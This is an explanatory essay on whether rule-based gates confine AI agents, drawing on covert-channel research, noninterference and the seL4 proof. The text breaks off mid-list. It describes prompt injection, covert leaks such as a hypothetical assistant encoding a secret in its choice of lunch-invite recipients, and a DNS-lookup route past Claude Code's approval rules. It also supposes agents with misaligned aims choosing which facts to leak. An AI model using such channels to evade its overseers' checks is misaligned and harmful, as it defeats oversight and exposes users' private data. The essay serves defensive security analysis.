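# Can rule-based gates confine an AI agent that combines permitted actions?

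## Agents, policy gates and what it means to confine a program

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that can carry out actions. The model only reads and writes text. The software turns some of that text into actions, such as sending a message, opening a web page or changing a booking, and returns the results for the model to read. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and sort mail, and much of this work requires access to private data. Many companies therefore check each action against a fixed rule before it is carried out, such as a rule that allows refunds below $500 and blocks larger ones.

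Such rules work well against a single forbidden action, but it is much less clear that they can stop an agent from leaking a secret through a series of permitted ones. Computer scientists have worked on the general problem since 1973, when Butler Lampson described *confinement*, the property that a program cannot pass information to anyone but its caller. Lampson was writing about ordinary programs, whose steps are fixed in advance, whereas people use agents mainly because their steps don't have to be.

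### The agent loop

The Amazon engineer Marc Brooker, in *Agent Safety is a Box*, defines an agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is an outside function, such as one that sends mail or queries a database. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps of the loop. An ordinary program sends the model a list of the available tools and their parameters, along with a conversation history that starts with the developer's standing instructions and the user's task. The model answers either with text for the user or with a request for a tool call, which consists of a function name and its arguments in a set format that the program can recognize. If the model requests a call, the program runs the function, appends the result to the history and sends the whole history back to the model. The program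 repeats these steps until the model produces a final answer.

In this arrangement, the model never executes anything. The surrounding program decides whether to run each requested call, so this is a natural place for a check. Everything a tool returns becomes part of the text from which the model picks its next call, so if a tool fetches an email from a stranger, the stranger's words become part of that text.

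### What a gate has to go on

A *gate* is code outside the model that allows or refuses a tool call by fixed rules. It runs after the model's request and before the function. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write it as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The researchers' gates read the database but never write to it or call a model. The researchers tested four of them on a simulated airline service desk, where the tools executed any well-formed request and the airline's policy existed only in a document that the model was told to follow. One gate checked the fare class, timing, insurance and flights already flown for each cancellation request. When a gate refused a request, the tool did not run, and the agent received a reason instead of a result and could try something else.

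Without gates, 78% of the failures they observed with OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini left the database wrong while no tool reported an error. With gates, the share of tasks the agent completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, almost entirely thanks to the cancellation gate. The larger gpt-5.2 still ran into a gate in 43 of 250 trials. Both models are old by now, so these rates say little about current agents. The guarantee does not depend on the rates, though: a write that the gate refuses stays refused whichever model requested it. (There is a catch even here. If a gate crashed, the test system let the call through.)

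A gate can check the tool's name, the arguments and the state of a database, and some designs also check earlier calls. It has no access to the agent's reason for making the call. For example, the message "Lunch at one?" is the same string whether the agent is arranging lunch or using the message as a signal.

The tool call an agent declares can also be a poor description of what happens next. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor at the boundary between an agent's sandbox and the host computer, points out that checks at the tool-call layer cover only declared actions. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) note in *Flowsh* that a single command to a shell, the text interface for running programs, can open many files and network connections. Because nobody can fully specify the user's intent in advance, *Kairos* concludes that a monitor limited to yes and no must make mistakes, either refusing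 legitimate work or letting attacks through.

### Determinism, mediation and confinement

People who recommend gates tend to conflate three claims. Determinism means that the gate gives the same answer to the same input. Mediation means that no call can skip the gate. Confinement means that the agent cannot leak information. Confinement does not follow from the other two, because they describe only the gate and how it is connected, while confinement depends on everything the agent can do.

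Determinism is useful, but a rule written into the model's instructions lacks it, because the rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it should control, and that text can override it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study that treats agents as operating systems, concludes that the check has to be outside the model. In Brooker's example, if code limits each refund to the purchase price and each order to one refund, the company can calculate its largest possible loss without considering prompts.

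Mediation is harder to achieve. In *Tool Selection Is Not Execution*, an individual's working draft for an internet standard, Das (2026) observes that a refusal does not prevent an effect if the agent can produce it by another path, such as a shell, a plugin or a second agent. The designer therefore has to find every path, including those through shared services that people don't usually think of as exits.

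Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, state as a theorem that if the authorization function is deterministic, covers every call and contains no language model, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that the function denies. This follows almost directly from the premises and applies only to denied actions. As Bhattarai and Vu explicitly say, a user with permission to send email can still send harmful email.

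A gate can enforce its rule reliably and still fail to confine the agent. Suppose a gate allows every message to a colleague. It always gives the same answer and no message can bypass it, but the agent can still paste a whole mailbox into a message. Real products have failed in a similar way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains but allowed the network tool ping without approval. The rule worked as written, but ping looks up a domain name before it does anything else, and that lookup can carry data out.

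Better rules help, but only to a limited extent if the gate judges each call separately. Das describes a case in which one agent may search and passes work to another that may run shell commands. Neither agent exceeds its own list of permitted tools, but their combined effect does. Brooker, who argues for gates, also concedes that today's authorization systems tend not to compose across tools. This weakness predates agents. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, wrote that access control restricts the release of information "but not its propagation". Once a program has legitimately read a file, the permission check does not control where the contents go.

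### An office assistant

For example, an employee, Ana, might have an assistant with tools to read her private mailbox, search the public web and message her colleagues. The gate allows all three, but messages can go only to addresses in the company directory. One email in the mailbox reveals whether the company will buy a rival.

An *explicit flow* copies secret data directly into an output. For example, Ana asks the assistant to send Ben a project update, and the assistant includes a sentence about the takeover. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* illustrates this kind of flow with the assignment `leak = secret`. The web search can also create an explicit flow, because it sends the query to somebody else's server, and the query may contain the rival's name. Kim and colleagues treat even a read-only page request as an output, because the server can store whatever the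 address contains.

An *implicit flow* reveals a secret through the program's choice of action, without copying any secret data. In Smith's example, a program sets a public variable to 0 if a secret number is even and to 1 if it is odd. The variable reveals the number's last binary digit, although the program never assigns the secret to anything. The assistant could do the same by writing "Lunch at one?" to Ben if the takeover is on and to Carla if it is off. A filter that searches messages for the rival's name would miss this because the message doesn't contain it. Sabelfeld and Myers show that when a program skips a step because of a secret, someone who notices the missing step also learns about the secret, and a run-time check has no write to examine.

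An *observer* is anyone who might receive leaked information, and what they can learn depends on what they can see. Ben sees his own inbox, an administrator with the message log sees every recipient and time, and the search company sees the queries but none of the messages. Sabelfeld and Myers state generally that a system protects confidential information only relative to a model of what attackers and users can observe. A proof that no information leaks to Ben may therefore not hold for the administrator.

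To track the takeover email beyond the mailbox, a gate needs a *label* attached to the data, recording who may read it or how far its source can be trusted. When data from two sources is combined, Costa and colleagues' rule is to keep only the readers that both sources allow. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ana, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ana and Carla may read a summary of the two. The combined result is also untrusted if either source is untrusted. The label on the takeover email lists only Ana, so a gate that checks labels can stop the pasted sentence from reaching Ben, even in paraphrase. FIDES, the label-tracking agent that Costa and colleagues built, restricts copying but does not restrict information that flows through a choice, such as the one between Ben and Carla.

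### Counting the bits

*Capacity* is the most information a channel can carry, in bits. Heusser and Malacaria calculate it for a program by counting the outcomes an observer can tell apart (*Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*, 2010). With k outcomes, the capacity is log₂ k.

For the choice between Ben and Carla, k = 2, and log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which is enough to answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether the takeover is on. If the assistant can choose among eight colleagues, k = 8, and log₂ 8 = 3 bits, enough to identify one target from a list of eight companies. Repeated choices multiply the outcomes, so their bits add up. Five messages, each to one of eight people, can form 8⁵ = 32,768 different sequences, or 15 bits. That is enough to leak a four-digit code from the mailbox, since 10,000 possible values need about 13.3 bits. A gate that judged each message separately would not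 detect the leak, because each message is only an invitation to lunch.

These figures hold for the administrator, who can see all the recipients. Ben can tell only whether he got a message in each round, so for him k = 2 and the maximum is 1 bit per round.

Capacity is an upper limit, and the actual leak may be far lower. Heusser and Malacaria give the example of a password check, which has a capacity of 1 bit because it has two outcomes, right and wrong. But if the password is a random 64-bit string, a single guess reveals on average only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits, since a wrong guess rules out one of some 18 billion billion possibilities. Capacity is still the safer number to use for an agent, because a sender who wants to leak can choose a code that makes all outcomes equally likely. Capacity falls to zero only at k = 1, when the observer sees the same thing whatever the secret is, a condition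 computer scientists call noninterference.

### Why an agent would leak

The best-known cause is *prompt injection*: instructions hidden in content the agent reads and meant to redirect it. An outsider sends Ana an email containing instructions for her assistant, which reads them while summarizing the mailbox. If the model follows them, someone without access to the mailbox is directing a program that has access. Training reduces this risk but does not remove it. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as one stream of text, and the markers that separate them are also text that an attacker can imitate. Bhattarai and Vu argue from this that an attacker has a nonzero chance of defeating any separation that a model learns from content alone. They offer a proof sketch and do not claim that every deployed agent will be compromised.

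No attacker is necessary, however. Costa and colleagues point out that models misread users and make needless calls even when all the data is trustworthy, and Reddy and colleagues' airline agent broke policy without anyone attacking it. Kim and colleagues add that pressure to finish a task can lead an agent to take unsafe actions. A model might also leak because its own aims differ from its user's. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore sets the same requirements whether the cause is manipulation, error or misaligned objectives. The cause probably affects the form of the leak, though. An accidental leak will mostly look like the pasted sentence, while a code made of lunch invitations requires a sender that intends it and a receiver who knows how to read it.

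### What a claim of confinement has to specify

"The gate confines the assistant" is therefore too vague to be true or false. To assess a real gate, we need to know which observer it protects against, on which channel, how many bits can still get through, and how much useful work it prevents. The lost work matters because an assistant that can neither send nor search is easy to confine but of little use to Ana.

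Kim and colleagues write that fetching a public web page is normally harmless unless the address contains confidential data, so a fixed list that always permits or always blocks the site is either insecure or too restrictive. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into gates, can restrict an agent to targets that the user has named. This rule interferes little with payments and requested bookings, but *NOMOS* describes it as too restrictive to be practical for open-ended messaging, where the agent finds out whom to contact by reading. Ana's assistant would run into this problem if she asked it to reply to everyone who wrote about the budget, because it would have to read her messages to identify the recipients.

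When a gate passes hard cases to a person, that person may approve them without much scrutiny. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users approve roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and become less attentive as the prompts accumulate. Their own system, Flowsh, is a shell that tracks labels and requests approval only when it cannot establish that an action is safe. On 17 office-type tasks, it needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox that had to request approval for everything it could not guarantee, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower.

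## Lampson's confinement problem and the limits later set for covert channels

In the early 1970s many people often shared one large computer, and a user could run a program that someone else had written and kept private. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how that user could stop the borrowed program from passing on the data it processed. He named the calling program the *customer* and the borrowed program the *service*, whose owner may want to see the customer's data.

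Designers already knew how to stop the service from reading anything the customer had not granted it, but the service could still do its work badly or pass the customer's data to its owner. A customer who gets wrong outputs can use them as evidence and ask for compensation, but will generally see no sign of a leak. Likewise, Ana may catch a bad summary from her assistant, but probably not a coded lunch invitation.

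Lampson wanted rules that would hold for any program, even one written to leak information. He did not require every program to keep working under them, so a program that tries to escape may get stuck. Such rules suit AI agents, because nobody can certify an agent's behavior beforehand. Schroeder de Witt (2026) applies the 1973 problem to AI agents in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* and observes that a learned system generally has no complete specification to check it against.

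### Three kinds of channel

Lampson lists seven possible leaks and sorts them into three kinds of channel. Five of the leaks use *storage* that the service can write and an outsider can read. The service can remember the data until its owner calls it, save it in a permanent or temporary file, or send it to another program as a message. The fifth, which is less obvious, relies on operating systems that prevent one program from writing a file while another reads it. On such a system, the owner can find out whether the service has a certain file open, so the service can send a bit just by opening a file it is allowed to read.

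Lampson's example of a *legitimate* channel is the bill. The service's owner has to receive it, but the service can choose an amount that encodes some of the data. If a bill may be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, it can carry up to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. He thought that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take much more.

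Lampson defines *covert* channels as those not intended for communication. A service can send a message by switching between heavy computing and heavy disk use, which changes the speed of the whole machine in a way another program can measure. Other programs add noise, but a suitable code gets the message through however small the effect is, as long as it isn't zero.

Ana's assistant could have all three. A draft in a shared folder is a storage channel, and the moment at which a message goes out is a covert one. The choice between inviting Ben and inviting Carla belongs with the bill, because the company wants the assistant to send messages and the leak uses a choice that the company left open. (Later writers use "covert channel" more broadly, for any path that carries information against the system's policy, including hidden uses of storage.)

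### Five rules

Lampson begins by requiring that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next, which he considered easy to enforce in most systems of the time. Ana's assistant would have to start every task with an empty history and no saved notes. The takeover email it read on Monday could not then influence a message it wrote on Tuesday, but Ana would have to explain her preferences again for each task. The rule does not prevent a leak within a single task in which the assistant both reads the mailbox and writes to Ben.

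*Total isolation* forbids a confined program to call any other program. This guarantees confinement for a program without memory, but Lampson calls it impractical because it must also forbid requests to the operating system, since even innocent-looking ones can leak information. Under this rule the assistant would lose all its tools, and Ana could only paste in an email and read the answer. If the model runs on a provider's servers, even sending it the email is a call to another program, so a strict reading would also require running the model on Ana's own machine. Cutting an agent's network connection is a modern, less strict version of total isolation.

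Under *transitivity*, any program that a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. The operating system has to be trusted, since it cannot be confined. Ana's company could confine a calendar program that runs on its own computers, but it cannot confine the search company's server, so it must either trust that company with the queries or give up web search. A second agent would have to work under the same limits as the first, which would prevent the kind of hand-off that Das described, from an agent that may search to one that may run commands.

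*Masking* goes further and lets the caller determine everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels. Lampson admits that it seems absurd at first for customers to write their own bills. But purchase orders work this way: the vendor publishes its prices, the customer calculates the total, and the vendor may turn the job down. (The vendor's program has to decide before it sees the data, or else the refusal itself could carry a bit.)

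For the assistant, masking means that Ana, or a program that has not read her mailbox, fixes the recipient, wording and time of every message and the text of every search. "Tell Ben the meeting is at three" meets this condition, but the request to reply to everyone who wrote about the budget does not. A system can also mask a single feature, for example by padding all messages to the same length.

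The last rule, *enforcement*, requires the operating system to make the program's covert-channel behavior match what the caller specified. It may have to slow the program down or generate unnecessary disk accesses. In Ana's office, messages might leave only on the hour, and the search tool might send one query a minute whether or not the assistant needed anything. A gate that can only allow or refuse calls cannot do this, so the company would need software that can also delay calls and generate dummy ones.

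### Finding every channel

These rules protect only against channels that somebody has thought of. Lampson argued that a trustworthy operating system was possible if its designers listed every channel and blocked each one, but he also wrote that "there is not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. His own list contained all the possibilities he had been able to think of, and he treated it as complete only for the sake of argument. Researchers have since formally proved isolation for seL4, a small operating system core, but such a proof covers only the channels included in its model of the machine. An agent's channels also change whenever someone connects another tool.

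Lampson also admits that enforcement may be expensive. A customer who can accept some leakage can more cheaply limit the capacity of the covert channels instead of closing them. Much of the later work takes this option, which requires someone to decide how much leakage is acceptable.

### The problem of time

Two years later, Lipner's *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* proposed a way to prove that an operating system closes the storage channels. The system enforces a formal policy on where borrowed programs may write. One such policy is the star property, which bars a program that can read secret data from writing anywhere that people without clearance could read. The label check that keeps the takeover sentence from reaching Ben is the same type of rule.

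Lipner concluded that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency. He expected that closing covert channels would impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", a phrase quoted from his paper in Purdue's lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*. But his estimate for legitimate channels concerns the computer's speed. An assistant that may not write to Ben after reading the mailbox runs as fast as before but can no longer do part of its job.

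Lipner proposed closing timing channels with *virtual time*, in which each program reads a clock that advances only with its own activity, so it cannot detect when another program slows it down. But users also have a sense of time outside the computer. According to Purdue, Lipner thought that closing these channels would be at least very difficult, and perhaps impossible where programs share physical resources.

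Lipner had written that an older rule, the high water mark, would handle the storage half of the problem as well as the star property did. The rule gives each new file the secrecy level of the most secret file its creator has read. Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, pointed out that this can itself open a channel. People without clearance cannot read the new files, but if they can see that the files exist, a program can send them a 10-bit message by choosing how many files to create. The same could happen at Ana's company if its labels kept Ben from opening the assistant's drafts but let him see how many there were.

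Timing channels could work in practice, though some engineers doubted it. On Multicians, a website about the early operating system Multics, Tom Van Vleck recalls telling his colleague Bob Mullen around 1976 that they were too slow and noisy to carry a useful signal. A few days later, Mullen showed him two programs on a busy MIT computer. Whatever Mullen typed into one came out of the other a few seconds later, with an occasional wrong letter. The sender only read pages of a public file or left them alone, and the receiver only read pages and timed the reads. Neither program broke Multics's existing rule against writing secrets to less secret places.

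Van Vleck concluded that any resource that programs share dynamically is a channel. To close a similar channel, the computer would have had to leave its processor idle instead of giving unneeded time to less secret programs. Two agents that share a quota of web searches are in much the same situation, since each can notice how much the other has used. Van Vleck proposed inspecting programs for hidden senders before letting them run on secret data, but this kind of certification isn't possible for a language model.

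### The limits of 1985

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) quantified "some amount of leakage". It graded computer systems from D (lowest) to A1 (highest). From class B2 upward, developers had to search for covert storage channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each. Class B3 extended the search to timing channels, and A1 required formal methods.

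An accompanying guideline gave three thresholds, in terms of what it called bandwidth, meaning a channel's maximum rate:

- More than 100 bits per second counted as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. The guideline says it "does not seem appropriate" to call a system secure if it can leak as fast as an ordinary device prints.
- Less than 1 bit per second was acceptable in most applications.
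- Above 1 bit in ten seconds, the system should, wherever possible, be able to audit use of the channel.

The Department of Defense based these figures on a trade-off. Many slow channels were so deeply built into a system's design that removing them would cost too much, and slowing them further would also slow legitimate users. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), the official handbook, acknowledges that no specific security policy justifies the limits of 1 and 0.1 bits per second.

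Classes C1 and C2, in which users decide who may read their files, had no covert-channel requirement. Gligor explains that in such a system a malicious program acting for a user can release data through ordinary requests, so there is little point in asking what it could release through hidden channels. By the same reasoning, Ana's company would have no reason to measure how much data the assistant could leak through lunch invitations until it had stopped the assistant from pasting the takeover email into a message.

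Auditing also offers limited protection. The criteria required that a system be able to audit covert channels, but not that anyone turn the auditing on. Gligor adds that an auditor generally cannot recover what a program leaked, because the sender may have encrypted it, and often cannot tell a covert signal from innocent use of the same function.

### The price of slowing a channel

In some cases, reducing a channel's rate takes less overhead than Lipner's remarks suggest. Gligor reports on "fuzzy time", a descendant of virtual time that randomizes the relation between a program's clock and the real one. It slowed a VAX, a common computer of the period, by only 5–6%. Another channel uses the numbers that an operating system assigns to running programs. If it assigns them in sequence, one program can tell whether another has just started something, which can convey 10 to 500 bits per second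 in most systems. Assigning the numbers at random could reduce that rate to almost nothing with negligible overhead. Both remedies add noise, which makes the signal harder to read but doesn't guarantee that the receiver learns nothing.

Closing a covert channel does much more harm when the channel depends on something that honest users need. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, studied a database that keeps copies of its data at several secrecy levels. A user at the lowest level can change an entry only if every user at a higher level accepts the change. A high-level user can therefore send a 1 by refusing and a 0 by accepting.

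To hide the signal, the system can make users refuse at random. If there are 13 other high-level users and everyone refuses 10% of the time, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15. But even when nobody is leaking, a change goes through only if all 15 users accept it. The probability of that is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, so a change needs almost five attempts on average. If everyone refuses 30% of the time, it needs more than 200.

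Moskowitz and Kang argued that practical high-assurance systems can never eliminate covert channels entirely. A main reason is that reliable systems need acknowledgements, and the more secret side can leak information through the timing of those it sends back. Their device, the pump, passes messages from the less secret side to the more secret one and delays each acknowledgement by a random amount based on the recent average delay. It loses little performance when both sides work at about the same speed, but they called it only "quasi-secure".

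### Short secrets

Limiting a covert channel's rate does not protect a short secret. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in 256 seconds, a little over four minutes. The table shows how long some secrets take to leak at the three rates in the 1985 guideline, assuming that every bit arrives correctly.

| Secret | 100 bits per second | 1 bit per second | 0.1 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
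| Whether the takeover is on (1 bit) | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| A four-digit code (14 whole bits) | 0.14 seconds | 14 seconds | 2 min 20 s |
| A 64-bit key | 0.64 seconds | 64 seconds | 10 min 40 s |
| A 256-bit key | 2.56 seconds | 4 min 16 s | 42 min 40 s |

Ana's assistant would stay far below these limits. If it leaks the four-digit code through five lunch invitations spread over a day, it sends at most 15 bits that day, or about 0.00017 bits per second. That is less than 1/500 of the rate at which the guideline recommends auditing.

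Gligor shows with two examples why a single limit cannot suit every system. In the first, a channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" rate, could leak a collection of 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A spy would need more than three minutes per image and would get less than 0.2% of the collection in an hour, so Gligor considers the threat negligible. In the second, a system creates 64-bit keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, leaving the spy more than seven hours to use it. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second for this system, so that the key expires before the last bit arrives.

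Rate limits also have a mathematical flaw, because capacity in bits per second is a long-run average. Moskowitz and Kang make the point with an imaginary channel that slows down as it is used. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2, the third 4, and so on, with each bit taking twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the capacity is

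lim (n → ∞) n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0 bits per tick.

The channel has a capacity of zero, yet it delivers 4 bits without error in the first 15 ticks. A channel that sends 100 error-free bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards also has a capacity of zero. A system could therefore pass any test based on capacity and still leak a password.

Moskowitz and Kang propose a *small message criterion* to supplement capacity. It defines what a system will tolerate by the length of a message in bits, the time it takes to get out, and the fidelity with which it arrives. For the eight-hour key, the criterion might forbid any channel that can deliver 64 bits within eight hours with enough fidelity to be useful. Fidelity matters because a damaged secret can still do harm. Someone who has 200 bits of a 256-bit key has only 2⁵⁶ possibilities left to try, which is within reach of a determined attacker.

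They proposed no standard values for the three quantities and expected designers to tighten them as data became more sensitive. The current US control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, likewise tells organizations to reduce covert channels to a maximum rate that they set themselves. The official note in myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth* warns that eliminating the channels completely usually reduces performance significantly.

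For Ana's takeover, the length is 1 bit and the time runs until the company announces the deal, which may be months away. If fidelity means the chance that the bit arrives correctly, the company can tolerate little more than 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss. The criterion then permits almost no leakage, so limiting the channel's capacity, usually the easier option, is not much easier than closing the channel.

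Schroeder de Witt argues that this difficulty arises whenever the sender can reason about what would do the most damage. An ordinary program does not select which part of a record to leak by how harmful it is, but a capable agent could use its only bit to reveal the most harmful fact, so a cap on leaked bits does not necessarily cap the harm. The argument is theoretical and does not show that present agents behave this way. The older reasoning still holds for secrets whose value is spread over many bits, such as the satellite images.

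## The seL4 proof and what a monitor can enforce

If Ana's company can tolerate almost no leakage about the takeover, it needs noninterference, which means the assistant's visible behavior must not depend on the secret at all. Researchers have proved a version of this for the seL4 operating-system core, under conditions that an office assistant would have trouble meeting. A gate has a more basic problem, because noninterference depends on what the agent would have done if the secret had been different, and a gate can check only what the agent actually does.

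### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced the definition. They describe a system as a state machine with a set of users and a set of commands. One function gives the state that follows each command, and another gives what each user sees in each state. A history w is a list of commands, each paired with the user who gave it. In simplified notation, view(w, u) is what user u sees after history w, and purge(w, G) is what remains of w after deleting every command from the users in group G. Group G does not interfere with group H if

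view(w, u) = view(purge(w, G), u) for every history w and every user u in H.

In plain words, nobody in H would see anything different if G had done nothing.

In the takeover example, G is the company's board, which emails Ana, and H contains only Ben. Suppose the board writes that the takeover is on, and Ana then asks her assistant to invite a colleague to lunch. Purging the board's email from this history leaves only Ana's request. If Ben gets an invitation when the email is in the history but not when it is purged, the board interferes with Ben. One such history refutes noninterference, so a proof has to cover every possible history, not just a thousand harmless ones.

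Goguen and Meseguer assume that users can learn things outside the system, but they don't try to describe how. They also leave out secrets that users infer from information they are allowed to see. For example, if Ben is allowed to see the room calendar and guesses that a takeover is coming because the lawyers have booked a week of meetings, his guess doesn't violate noninterference.

The original definition also requires a deterministic system, whereas language models usually choose their words partly at random. Some later definitions require only that the same outputs be possible whatever the secret is, which can be far too weak. Suppose the assistant invites Ben 99% of the time and Carla 1% of the time if the takeover is on, and the reverse if it is off. Both invitations are always possible, yet the choice can reveal about 0.92 bits of information about the takeover. *Hyperproperties*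 (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) formally defines several versions, including *probabilistic* noninterference, which requires that the secret not change the probability of anything the observer sees.

### The seL4 theorem

A *kernel* is the part of an operating system that controls memory, processor time and communication between programs. seL4 is a very small kernel that can divide programs into partitions and restrict which partitions may send information to which others. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved in *seL4* that the kernel enforces those restrictions, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked every step. Their proof applies to the 8,830 lines of C code that implement the kernel. The proof for INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial kernel, instead applies to a hand-written model, which is connected to the code only by informal argument.

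Murray and colleagues assume that all software outside the kernel is malicious, has complete information about the system's code and configuration, and cooperates to leak a secret. The result therefore meets Lampson's requirement that the rules hold for any program, including an AI agent. The partition can hold a complete Linux system with its applications.

The theorem compares two possible states of the machine that agree on the scheduler's data, on a chosen partition p, and on every partition that is allowed to send information to p, directly or through others. All other partitions may differ. If the machine runs for the same number of steps from each state, p ends up with the same contents in both cases. A partition with no permitted route to p therefore can't affect what p contains.

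Murray and colleagues call this property *nonleakage*. Unlike the 1982 definition, it lets partitions observe how often the others run. This reveals no secrets because seL4 follows a fixed schedule.

The seL4 proof works one step at a time. After a step, the contents of a partition p may depend only on p itself, the scheduler and, if it is allowed to send to p, the partition that was running. If this holds for every step, it holds for any number of steps. The proof covers an abstract specification of 4,970 lines and extends to the C code through an earlier proof that the code does only what the specification allows.

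A proof that a specification is secure doesn't always carry over to code that obeys it. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a specification that lets a program output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but a program that always outputs the secret also obeys the specification. Murray and colleagues therefore had to remove every user-visible choice that the seL4 specification left open. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. The earlier proof that the C code matches its specification had taken about 25 person-years.

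### The conditions on the theorem

Each partition runs for a fixed time in a fixed order. If it has no work, the processor idles until its time is up, which is the waste Van Vleck described for Multics. The kernel accepts no interrupts except from its timer, so a program has to keep checking its devices for new data. Devices may not write directly to memory. The result applies to a computer with one processor and assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the startup code and 450 lines of assembly code are correct.

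Links between partitions also have to be permanent. seL4 deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a partition that gives up a reference could detect whether another partition still holds one. People who had worked on seL4 for years had not considered this channel until the proof exposed it. Storing a spare copy of each such reference where no partition can delete it closes the channel. An agent that gains and loses tools during a task doesn't fit easily into this fixed arrangement.

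If a sender has to wait for the receiver, the wait reveals something about what the receiver is doing. For one-way communication, seL4 therefore allows only shared memory and notifications that don't make the sender wait. Murray and colleagues had to prove that sending a notification has the same visible effect on the sender whatever state the receiver is in.

Suppose Ana's company puts her assistant in one partition and the network connection in another. If the assistant isn't allowed to send to the network, it can't leak the takeover email through any channel in the model, but it can't write to Ben either. If it is allowed to send, the theorem doesn't limit what it sends, so it could leak the email in a code made of lunch invitations.

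The company could also put a gate in a third partition and allow information to pass from the assistant to the gate and from the gate to the network, with no direct route from the assistant to the network. The theorem guarantees that no information from the assistant bypasses the gate, at least through the channels in the model. This is very strong mediation, but confinement still depends on what the gate lets through.

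### Time protection

The theorem doesn't cover timing channels, because its model of the machine has no detailed clock. Murray and colleagues acknowledged that seL4 has such channels. For instance, a partition can delay the start of the next one by making a system call just before its time runs out. They argued that nobody could fully prevent timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and that the best one could expect was to reduce their capacity.

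In *Time Protection* (2018), Ge and colleagues proposed a more ambitious remedy for channels in the parts of a processor that make it faster, such as caches, which hold recently used data. When two programs share a cache, one can displace the other's data by reading its own memory, and the other can detect this because its reads become slower. Under time protection, the kernel gives each program its own part of the larger caches. It clears the smaller ones whenever it switches programs and then waits until a set time, so the duration of the switch reveals nothing.

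This requires hardware support. The x86 and Arm processors that Ge tested had no instruction for clearing some of this state, so the kernel could not close some channels. Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that a research processor based on the open RISC-V design now has the missing features.

Proving time protection has taken longer. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) predicted that researchers could prove it for hardware that met the requirements. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) set out a way to connect time protection to the existing seL4 proofs, but stated that no proof of freedom from timing channels existed yet.

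The team planned to record every memory address that the kernel touches. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (slides, Sison 2026) reports that this caused more than 685 breakages in the existing proofs, even after the team had repaired others, because many of those proofs relied on nothing changing at points where the record now changed. The team has since rethought its approach, and the program for September's seL4 Summit (2026) still described the verification as ongoing. The plan starts with partitions that don't communicate and later adds one-way communication, which is the least an assistant would need. Even with a finished proof, a recipient could still use a clock to tell when an assistant chose to send a message.

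### Two runs of the assistant

Now suppose Ana's assistant runs on an ordinary computer behind a gate. She asks it to check her mail and then invite someone from her team to lunch. The table shows what it does in two runs that differ only in the content of one email.

| Step | If the takeover is on | If the takeover is off | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the mailbox | Reads the mailbox | Allows |
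| 2 | Writes "Lunch at one?" to Ben | Writes "Lunch at one?" to Carla | Allows |

Every call follows the rules, and neither run looks suspicious on its own. You can detect the leak only by comparing the two runs and seeing that the recipient changes with the secret.

A more careful gate wouldn't solve this. A second assistant might always invite Ben, whatever the mailbox contains. If the takeover is on, both assistants make the same calls with the same arguments and get the same results. A gate whose decision depends only on the run must therefore treat them alike, either letting the first leak one bit of information or blocking the second's harmless invitation. Keeping a complete log or reading the email itself doesn't help, because those are also identical.

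### What a halting monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved a general limit of this kind for any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops it when it is about to break a rule. He found that substituting an acceptable step instead of stopping the program makes no material difference, so the limit also applies to a gate that answers a forbidden call with an explanation and lets the agent continue.

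A policy, in Schneider's terms, is a test on the whole set of runs that a program can produce. A monitor can enforce it only if it meets three conditions:

- The policy judges each run alone. Formally, there is a test p on single runs, and a program with the set of runs R satisfies the policy exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ in R.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing later can repair it. The monitor can't let a bad step pass in the hope that a good one will follow.
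- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

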